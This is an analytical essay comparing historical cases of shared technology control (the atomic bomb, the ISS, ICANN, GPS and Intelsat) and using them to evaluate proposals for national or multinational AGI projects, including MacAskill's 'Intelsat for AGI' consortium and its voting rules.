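The United States opened its space station to Russia in 1993. It had planned the station with Europe, Japan and Canada, but costs had risen so far that the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it that June. Russia had the most experience of long stays in space and was planning a new station of its own. The US government also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed, because it feared they would sell their skills to countries building missiles. Russia agreed to restrict its sales of rocket technology and turned the core of its planned station into a module of the joint one.

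Each partner in the International Space Station kept legal control of the modules it supplied. The Russian part provides most of the propulsion and the American part most of the electricity, which makes it hard for either country to leave. The partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It never included China, which built its own station after the US Congress barred NASA in 2011 from most direct work with China.

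Washington also gave up its control over internet names, though much more slowly. Computers find a website by looking up its name, and the lookup starts from one master list of endings such as .org. In 1998 the Commerce Department handed daily management of that list to ICANN, a new Californian non-profit, and planned to end its oversight within about two years, but the department kept the power to approve changes until October 2016. Many governments resented the arrangement, and their complaints increased after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

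The Commerce Department agreed to give up its oversight of ICANN on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Foreign governments therefore advise ICANN, but companies, engineers and users have most of the formal power. Some Republicans in Congress objected, and four states sued to stop the transfer, but the department only had to let a contract expire. The United States gave away little of military importance. It also had some reason to leave, because other countries could have set up rival lists, which would have split the internet.

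The United States shared the Global Positioning System (GPS) with other countries while keeping control of it. Anyone may use the civilian signal for free, but the US military runs the satellites and deliberately made that signal less accurate until 2000. Russia maintained a system that the Soviet Union had begun during the Cold War. The European Union and China built Galileo and BeiDou, largely because they did not want to depend on satellites that Washington could restrict in a crisis. China completed its global network in 2020.

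GPS shows a risk in plans to offer other countries the benefits of AI without a share in its control. Free access to GPS was enough for most countries, which never built navigation satellites of their own, but not for those with the money and skill to compete. An AI monopoly would have to win over those countries.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Military value | Position of the other side | What the leader needed | American law and politics | Result |
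|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, with Britain | Very high | Had paused its own programme | Scientists, later uranium | No obstacle in 1943, a ban on most sharing from 1946 | Shared in wartime, then mostly closed |
| Atomic bomb, offer to the Soviet Union | Very high | About three years from a test | Very little | Sharing needed approval by Congress | No agreement |
| Space station | Low | Ahead in long stays | Money and experience | Congress close to cancelling | Shared, and still in use |
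| Internet names | Low | Could set up rival lists | Worldwide acceptance | A contract could expire | Handed to a non-profit body |
| GPS | High | Soviet system in development | Nothing | Under military control | Service shared, control kept |

Military value explains much of how far the United States opened each technology, since the two it fully opened had little. But it cannot explain the Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a say over the use of the atomic bomb. Whether the leader needed something from the other country seems to matter at least as much. Britain's position improved when it had scientists or ore to offer, and Russia's experience in space helped it join the International Space Station.

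How close the other country was to matching American capability had no consistent effect. Russia's strength in space made it a useful partner, while the Soviet Union's progress toward a bomb made it unwilling to stop working on one. Domestic law was partly a result of the other factors, because Congress passed the McMahon Act to protect what it thought was a military secret, but the Act then became an obstacle itself. Five American cases are not enough to determine which factor matters most, and another government might behave differently.

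If the pattern holds for AI, the United States would share control much more readily with the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, whose chip industries it needs, than with China. AI has great military value, and Chinese companies may be only months behind. Another difficulty, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, is that nobody has identified a point beyond which a country gains little from more AI, as it does from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate. The leading country might therefore never feel that it had enough to stop.

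### Proposals for a national AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known proposal in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies. The leading laboratories would join the project, which would run on an enormous secure computing cluster. Democracies would develop the technology together in a close alliance modeled on the Quebec Agreement. A wider group of countries would receive peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. Once the American lead was clear, the United States would offer China a deal.

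Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, but did not propose sharing control with other countries. Britain quickly lost the benefits of the Quebec Agreement, which weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's alliance. Allies who joined a national AI project would be wise to ask for a treaty approved by Congress, and to keep some of the chips and models on their own territory.

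In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a rival that saw the United States about to win would have strong reasons to attack or sabotage the project. The race would also leave less time to ensure that people could control the system. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have enough power to overwhelm American democracy.

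Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 1. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that raise each side's confidence could be enough to end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth 4 and joint restraint 3, and racing would be better by one point whatever the rival did.

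The disagreement is therefore about whether winning the race would be worse for a country than an agreement by all sides to stop. A president who is confident that American engineers can control superintelligence, and that China will not attack, faces a prisoner's dilemma and has no reason to stop. Stalin seems to have seen the atomic race in much the same way. Katzke and Futerman have a good argument against people who believe superintelligence would be all-powerful, but a weaker one against people who expect it to bring a large, ordinary advantage.

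*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

These arguments are a serious problem for this route, because the dangerous period comes before the leader has offered anything. A government could shorten that period by announcing its terms for sharing at the start and admitting partners while the project was still small. Forethought gives another reason to prepare early, which is that if a private company came close to AGI, the government would probably take over in a hurry, without foreign partners.

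The blogger Signore Galilei concludes from the Baruch Plan, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), that limited, targeted controls may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Governments eventually founded the IAEA, which inspects national nuclear programmes but does not own them.

### Whether a national AGI project exists

As of December 2026, no government has publicly started a project to build AGI. The closest American candidate by reputation is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. People often compare it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as an effort to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

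In practice Genesis mostly funds research that uses AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence for Science* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. "Super intelligence" in that title means AI tools for scientists, not the superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman write about. The latest large grants pay for work such as modelling a fusion device, extracting rare-earth elements and designing enzymes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

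The budget is also far too small for a frontier developer. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and similar help. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil has also had to dispute reports that his office diverts other research funds to the mission. The government depends on the companies for the most capable models, the reverse of what a national project would need.

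Genesis could still become the start of such a project. The Department of Energy already runs laboratories that do classified work, has large supercomputers and has brought about 70 organisations into a consortium. Gil also talks about making the tools available to collaborators abroad, though this would let them use a service, as with GPS, without giving them control over it. The US government would need to fund its own frontier training runs and gain authority over the companies' models before it had a project comparable to the Manhattan Project to open to other countries.

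China has not announced a state AGI project either. The US or Chinese government could be hiding one, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project. A frontier project would be hard to hide today, because it would need huge numbers of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and many researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. A smaller classified programme that adapts commercial models for military use would be much easier to hide, but it would not put its government ahead of the companies.

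## A consortium of allied democracies that later admits others

Britain negotiated alone for its share in the atomic bomb, and lost most of it once the United States no longer needed British help. Allies that agreed on common terms before an American AGI project existed might get a better deal. The most detailed plan of this kind is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", by the philosopher William MacAskill.

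MacAskill calls his plan tentative. He does not expect to continue this line of research, is sure many of the details are wrong, and has grown more hesitant about the plan since first writing it. He now thinks an intelligence explosion may be milder than he had assumed, and that commercial incentives may be enough to make companies solve the problem of controlling AI. He gave exact numbers anyway so that people could criticise them, but he does not discuss some of their consequences.

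### How the consortium would form

Advocates in the United States would first persuade its government to open talks, and a group of other democracies would form a coalition before the talks began. Members of the interim treaty would have to agree on permanent terms within five years after AGI was developed or by 2045, whichever came first, so the temporary rules would probably still apply while the project built AGI.

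Nine states would found the body. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because he wants China to be able to join. Taiwan could buy shares later as "Chinese Taipei", and might get them at a discount in return for providing chip factories. But without Taiwan, the coalition would lack its strongest bargaining asset when it first negotiated with the United States.

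Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside it. They would also have to let overseers check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The monopoly would therefore cover the systems most likely to set off an intelligence explosion, but companies might still build other large models.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that give up frontier training and do not attack members. Half of that would be divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to population, so India would get roughly 1 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

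If countries in good standing pay nothing for their shares, the other shareholders have to cover the full cost. The United States would then pay 52/90 of it, or about 58 per cent. For a $1 trillion training run, the United States would pay about $580 billion and the eight allies an average of about $21 billion each.

### What the votes add up to

Votes are proportional to equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other holders 48 per cent between them. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include the choice of contractor, limits on the values the AI is trained to have, the release of a model, and changes to the treaty itself. The other holders could not pass anything against American wishes.

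If every share carries a vote, the United States needs 14.7 more percentage points to reach the two-thirds required for a major decision. The eight allies together could supply them, because the nine founders hold 67 per cent of the shares. That leaves 33 per cent for everyone else, just too little to block a decision. Even if China bought all the shares on sale and won over every country in good standing, it could not stop anything on which the founders agreed.

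Companies and individuals can own shares but cannot vote. If their shares drop out of the count, the American position changes a good deal:

| Who holds the 23 points on sale | Do countries in good standing vote? | Points that count | American share | Points the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
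| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

It is unclear whether countries in good standing can vote. The draft treaty gives them equity and ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries are not members. The United States could reach two-thirds alone without companies buying all 23 points. If countries in good standing vote, companies would need to buy 22 points, and if they don't, 12. If unsold shares do not count, the United States would have two-thirds alone from the first day, before the project had sold any of these shares.

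In MacAskill's summary of the design, a second rule prevents this by requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision as well. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision.

The draft treaty text in his appendix omits the founding-members rule. Read literally, it would let the United States amend the treaty alone, choose the contractor and decide which countries were in good standing if companies owned the shares on sale. The draft puts half of the computing power in the United States and the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries", which could also mean the United States. These are probably drafting mistakes in a plain-English sketch, but allied governments would be signing the treaty, not the summary. They could ask for the missing rule, or for a two-thirds threshold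 measured against all equity, regardless of who owned it.

Other voting rules would protect small members better. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that unanimity makes states more willing to join, because nobody can exploit them, but slows decisions. Security organisations often use it. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he assumes it would not accept less.

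### Switches and split keys

Votes matter little if the host country can take over the data centres. MacAskill's summary therefore adds two physical safeguards, which are also missing from the draft treaty. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

He suggests protecting the weights with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. To require six of the nine founding governments, the project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and give each founder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders acting together would learn nothing about it.

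This protects a stored model much better than a running one, because the project has to decrypt the weights to use them, and half of its computers would be on American soil. The switches are meant for that case, but they would work only if the host could not disconnect them. If any one founder could use them, New Zealand could shut down a project that had cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars. MacAskill suspects that Washington would refuse such an arrangement. He offers a milder alternative, in which each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only those.

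### What each side would gain

In a consortium, the United States would share the cost and get first claim on the most advanced chips, and perhaps a promise that nobody else could buy them. It would also keep foreign researchers who might be reluctant to help one country become dominant. Some Americans might prefer an international project, especially if they distrusted the president at the time.

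The allies want a say in AGI. In MacAskill's account, they could also threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. With more time, they could start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that several governments created partly to avoid an American monopoly.

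Most of these threats look far-fetched today, as MacAskill admits. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was close, because a country facing total disempowerment would accept large costs. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, since the coalition asks for so little. But such modest demands would also gain the allies little, though they could block some major decisions if the treaty included the founding-members rule.

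He also thinks American leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. The main attraction of a consortium would then be sharing costs, which is a weaker argument for a government whose companies are already raising enormous sums from private investors.

### How much leverage Washington uses alone

American chip rules already apply to data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will sell more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

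A stock of 750 chips is small for a frontier developer. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 750 chips would take about a century to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and about 39 days to reach the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose in their draft ban.

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre later begins selling that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, although companies based in the United States can still ship to their own sites there if they report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also affects friendly countries such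 as Israel, whose chip designers can't qualify for the status that exempts designers in many allied countries, so some face immediate disruption (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

The United States did all this without giving any ally a vote, and it already has many of the powers a consortium would need to police outsiders. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that remain.

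American power over chips depends on other countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply materials and memory that chipmakers could not easily replace. When Washington pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, both tightened their rules in 2023, and neither got a share in American AI in return. These allies would have more leverage if they bargained together, but ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate.

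Most of MacAskill's other founders have since joined an American framework one at a time. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, and it had grown to 24 members by June. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, lists six of the eight among its members: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Netherlands and Germany. The declaration is a non-binding political statement, but French critics still described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe". A coalition formed in advance was supposed to let these countries bargain as a group. They could still do so, but they have already given the United States some of the supply chain cooperation that they might have traded for a share of control.

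### Why founders might start small

There is a theoretical reason to start with nine states, which is fewer than most treaties have. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an organisation can often reach deeper cooperation by beginning with the most committed states and admitting the rest later. An organisation that starts with everyone has to settle for rules that its reluctant members can accept.

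Suppose five states would like rules with a strictness of 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1, and any change needs the votes of two-thirds of the members. If all five begin together with no rules, four must agree to each tightening, so the rules stop at 3. If the three states that want the strictest rules begin alone, only two must agree, and the rules reach 8. When the other two join, three of the five members would prefer weaker rules, but weakening them takes four votes, so the rules stay at 8.

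The founders make the rules, and latecomers can accept them or stay out, much as countries that join the European Union must adopt its existing laws. Latecomers may join even if they wish the consortium had never been founded, because the founders can make staying out worse than joining on their terms. Lloyd Gruber called this ability "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). MacAskill's trade penalties for countries that keep training frontier models are meant to work this way.

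Starting with a few members makes a consortium easier to found but leaves the hardest one to recruit until last. For AI, the weak point of this approach is the assumption that reluctant states will eventually prefer to join. In many areas, such as pollution, a strict agreement among a few countries does some good while the others decide. An AI consortium that had to wait ten years for China would not be a monopoly during that time, unless it was so far ahead that Chinese laboratories didn't matter.

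Later members might also weaken the consortium. China, for example, would bring its own researchers and chips, and could ask for changes to the voting rules before it joined. The founders might agree, because by then they would want China's membership more than that of any small ally.

### Entente, Chips for Peace and the middle powers

Dario Amodei described a more confrontational alliance in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies secures the chip supply chain, develops powerful AI quickly and slows its adversaries by keeping chips and equipment from them. It then uses its lead to gain military superiority and to offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that support the coalition. Eventually its adversaries are so isolated that they are better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

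Amodei's coalition would not be a monopoly, at least at first, because several companies would develop the AI. But if the last step worked, only the coalition's members would remain at the frontier, though they would not necessarily control it together. Amodei doesn't set out how the democracies would share power among themselves, which is what MacAskill's plan is mostly about.

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is a more cautious proposal. It is named after "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use their control of chips to keep non-members from undercutting those two commitments. Each country would keep its own companies and regulator. Governments could do much of this under existing laws, and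 the November chip rule is already a rough version of the proposed chip controls. Benefit sharing has had much less attention. A government that wanted a monopoly later could treat Chips for Peace as an early stage, because the members would already have had to agree on what counts as frontier AI and how to detect violations.

Some plans leave out both superpowers at the start. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership of "bridge powers". If the partnership built advanced AI, it would have something to trade with Washington, and MacAskill's threat of an Airbus for AGI would be more credible. The main problem is cost. Airbus also took decades to catch up with Boeing, in an industry that changed much more slowly than AI.

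*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would ban superintelligence among its members instead of building it. The coalition would use economic pressure and the promise of security to draw in more countries, until the superpowers found it better to join. It wouldn't need to develop frontier AI, but it would need enough trade power to make the United States and China change course, and most of the countries concerned depend on one or the other.

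### Whether rivals would join or form their own bloc

China has already founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

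The number has since grown. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) counts 38 signatories, and Pakistan's foreign minister has spoken of about 50 members, according to SANA's *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين*.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the agreement. Any state may apply to join, and each member, including China, would have one vote. Members are to decide by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 make a quorum and 14 of those could carry a decision (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds). The agreement needed only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras worries that this could leave a very small group in charge at first, and that the organisation's future would be in doubt if few others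 joined.

WAICO could be founded quickly because its members give up little. It deals only with civilian AI, and its tasks are to match suppliers with users, train people, align national strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. None of these tasks limits what a member may train or creates a common developer, so WAICO is a rival to Pax Silica more than to Intelsat for AGI. But it gives China a group of countries to which it could offer models and chips if a Western consortium cut them off. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that an Iranian official at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries.

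A draft State Department letter that Reuters saw in August tells 35 partners that they cannot combine the American framework with conflicting initiatives: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. In November, by contrast, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

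Philenews' *Κίνα προς ΕΕ* noted that no European Union country had joined China's world AI organization by late October. The European Commission denied having received a formal invitation and mentioned its membership of Pax Silica (Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*).

The November rule adds licence requirements for five countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which all helped found WAICO. The stated reason is the risk that chips will end up in China. But countries that find it harder to buy American chips have more reason to keep a Chinese alternative open. The trade penalties in MacAskill's plan might have the same effect unless the benefits for countries in good standing were generous and came early.

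A monopoly run by nine rich states would also meet broader resistance. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reported that in November a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on the importance of preventing a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. The vote is an imperfect measure of opinion, because some governments were probably voting on Russia rather than the text. North Korea and Belarus were among the co-authors, and Western states objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also said at the launch of WAICO that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind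 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Many smaller countries might still accept good standing, since few of them could train a frontier model anyway and they would give up very little. China would give up a great deal, in return for at most 23 per cent of the votes and no power to block the founders. To give China a veto, the founders would have to sell it about 34 per cent. After the shares reserved for countries in good standing, the founders would be left with 56 per cent, a loss of 11 points, and could no longer pass major decisions by themselves. MacAskill presumes that Washington would not accept China even as a founding member.

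### Leaks and the race

A consortium gives spies more places to target. Klaus Fuchs, who passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British team, though Theodore Hall, another spy there, was American. MacAskill lists weaker information security among a consortium's drawbacks compared with a purely American project. He proposes to address this by splitting the model weights and imposing very strict security, and five of the founders already trust one another with intelligence.

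These safeguards protect the models better than the ideas behind them. Encryption cannot stop a researcher from revealing how the project trains its systems. Building more data centres in more countries also means vetting more staff. Leaks would matter most to a monopoly that relied on its lead, because one well-placed leak could remove much of it.

The other objection is that an alliance of democracies would make the race worse. The physicist Max Tegmark made this argument against Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He wrote that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so a coalition that hurries to build it first would probably lose control of it, and there would be no winner. China would also have the same reasons to speed up or to sabotage the project as if the United States raced alone.

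Supporters reply that a race is already under way, with no shared control and nothing for the losers. MacAskill invites China to join, leaves Taiwan out of the founding group and wants a larger lead so that the project can pause at dangerous moments. These points have some merit, but he also accepts that the project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, and would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over its development. Chinese officials would see the larger runs long before any pause, and would have only the founders' word that a pause was coming.

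## Intelsat: how the United States shared control of satellite communications

MacAskill named his plan after Intelsat because the United States chose to share control of satellite communications despite its long technological lead. At the start of 1964 it was the only country that had launched communications satellites. By August it had founded Intelsat, in which other countries owned part of the satellite system and voted on how to run it.

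### From Kennedy's speech to the first satellite

The Soviet Union put the first person into space on 12 April 1961. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both in a speech to Congress on 25 May. Cochetti (2024) notes that people often forget the satellite system, although Kennedy asked for $50 million to pay for it.

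Officials then argued over who should own the system. The Defense Department wanted a private company because it thought a public one would need slow legislation. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department feared a private monopoly. Congress settled the question in August 1962 with the Communications Satellite Act, which set up the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company under government influence. Telephone and telegraph companies got half of its shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The act also required the president to supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments and ensure that other countries could take part.

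The United States had consulted no other country before it made this commitment and had little idea what the partnership would look like, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). COMSAT preferred to negotiate with one country at a time, but the Europeans had formed a conference of 22 governments and refused. Their representative wrote in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common" (US State Department, *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*). COMSAT gave way, but the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

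Eighteen nations sent representatives to the final conference in Washington in July 1964, according to a note to Johnson's *Statement by the President on the Agreements* (1964). The treaty opened for signature on 20 August and took effect the same day, because it needed the unreserved signatures of only two governments. Eleven of the first fifteen signatories were bound at once, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The others could apply the treaty provisionally while their parliaments considered it. A founder that had neither approved nor applied it within nine months would lose its place, and the remaining members would divide its share.

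COMSAT launched the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

The founders took only two years to get from the act of Congress to the treaty, partly because a US programme was already under way. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before anyone signed, and the new members had to pay their share of what it had already spent. Intelsat was therefore as much a national project opened to other countries as it was an alliance.

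### Why the United States did not act alone

The United States had the technology and could raise the money to build the system by itself. COMSAT's first share sale, in June 1964, brought in $200 million, the amount the founders estimated the system would cost.

The United States chose to have partners partly because of its contest with the Soviet Union. The Soviets had the better record in spaceflight, but the Americans led in communications satellites, so a working global system would be a quick victory. It would also carry American television and telephone links to newly independent countries. In his *Letter to the Vice President* of June 1961, Kennedy (1961) asked for particular attention to "newly developing nations". Imposing a system on the world would have done much less for the United States' reputation than creating one that other countries joined freely.

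Officials also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, the company that carried almost all international calls from the United States. In 1960 AT&T told regulators that it planned its own global system, using satellites at medium altitude. These satellites move across the sky, so the system would need many of them, and expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, so a simpler antenna can use it. The Pentagon preferred geostationary satellites because its forces could use small portable stations. Early control of Intelsat let the United States push successfully for the geostationary design.

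The third reason was that the United States could launch satellites by itself but needed other countries to connect international calls. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and the government at the far end usually ran the telephones. Governments also had to agree on which radio frequencies satellites could use, in a body where each country had one vote. An American position paper for a meeting in Rome in February 1964 accepted that some European participation was desirable for a commercially viable system.

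Washington was in a hurry because, according to the same paper, American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the country had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. The paper expected the Europeans to press for assurances about the permanent organisation, which the United States might have to give in return for COMSAT managing the temporary one. Under the resulting bargain, the United States got control while the important technical choices were still open, and the Europeans got a promise of new terms at a time when they expected to be stronger.

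The United States also invited the Soviet Union. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended holding talks in June 1964, because by then the negotiations with Europe would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". The Soviet Union did not join. At the talks in Geneva, its delegates objected to American majority control, to votes based on telephone traffic, and to the new body's power to set the terms for countries that joined later.

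### Counting the votes

Each founder's votes matched its share of the costs, which negotiators based on estimates of its long-distance telephone traffic. These estimates favoured the United States because they included domestic long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The British had looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model for weighted voting, according to the notes to Slotten (2015), *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*.

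The United States started with a 61.0 per cent share, according to the treaty as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The nineteen quotas listed there add up to exactly 100. New members could receive at most 17 per cent in total, which would leave each founder with 83 per cent of its original share, so the American share could not fall below 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). Hadshar and MacAskill give a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a minimum of 50.5 per cent, but these figures are inconsistent, because 60.1 × 0.83 is only 49.9. Two digits were probably swapped in the 60.1 figure.

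The difference matters because most decisions needed only a simple majority, which the United States could otherwise have lost. Fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. If the members had not agreed within 60 days, the American votes plus 8.5 points from other members were enough to choose the satellite for the first global network, and to approve budgets, contracts and launches until that network was complete.

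| Members voting with the United States | Points they add | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The European founders held 30.5 points between them. If they voted together, the United States could get only 8.5 points from other members, so Europe could block any of the fourteen matters for 60 days. After that, Canada, Australia and Japan, which Washington had insisted on including, had exactly enough votes between them to let the United States go ahead with the first network. Britain, the largest European member, was a tenth of a point short of being able to do the same.

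Each new member reduced the founders' shares in proportion, but the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 stayed fixed. Canada, Australia and Japan together fell below 8.5 as soon as anyone else joined. Europe lost more, because once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they and the three non-European allies could together supply 12.5 points, and a united Europe could no longer block anything without help. By 1972 the American share had fallen to about 52 per cent, which implies that newcomers held nearly 15 per cent, enough to get the United States past the threshold without any other founder. Many newcomers were developing countries that had much to gain from the system and were probably easier for Washington to persuade.

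Members made most decisions unanimously, so the formal votes may have mattered mainly as a background threat. But the United States had more influence than its votes alone gave it, because COMSAT both cast the American votes and managed the system. COMSAT could not place a contract above $500,000 without the other members' approval. The treaty also required it to spread work among members in rough proportion to their shares, but only where bids were equal in price and quality, and American companies usually made better bids. By 1972 Intelsat was spending about 92 per cent of its money in the United States.

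Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts for free, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and equipment. The treaty exempted launcher technology from this sharing, which was the part with the greatest military value because launchers could also carry nuclear warheads.

### What the United States gave up

The 1964 treaty required the members to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and to aim to have them in force a year later. The first conference met in February 1969 and a second in 1970. Japan and Australia then proposed the compromise on which the final text was based. The members agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years after the target date.

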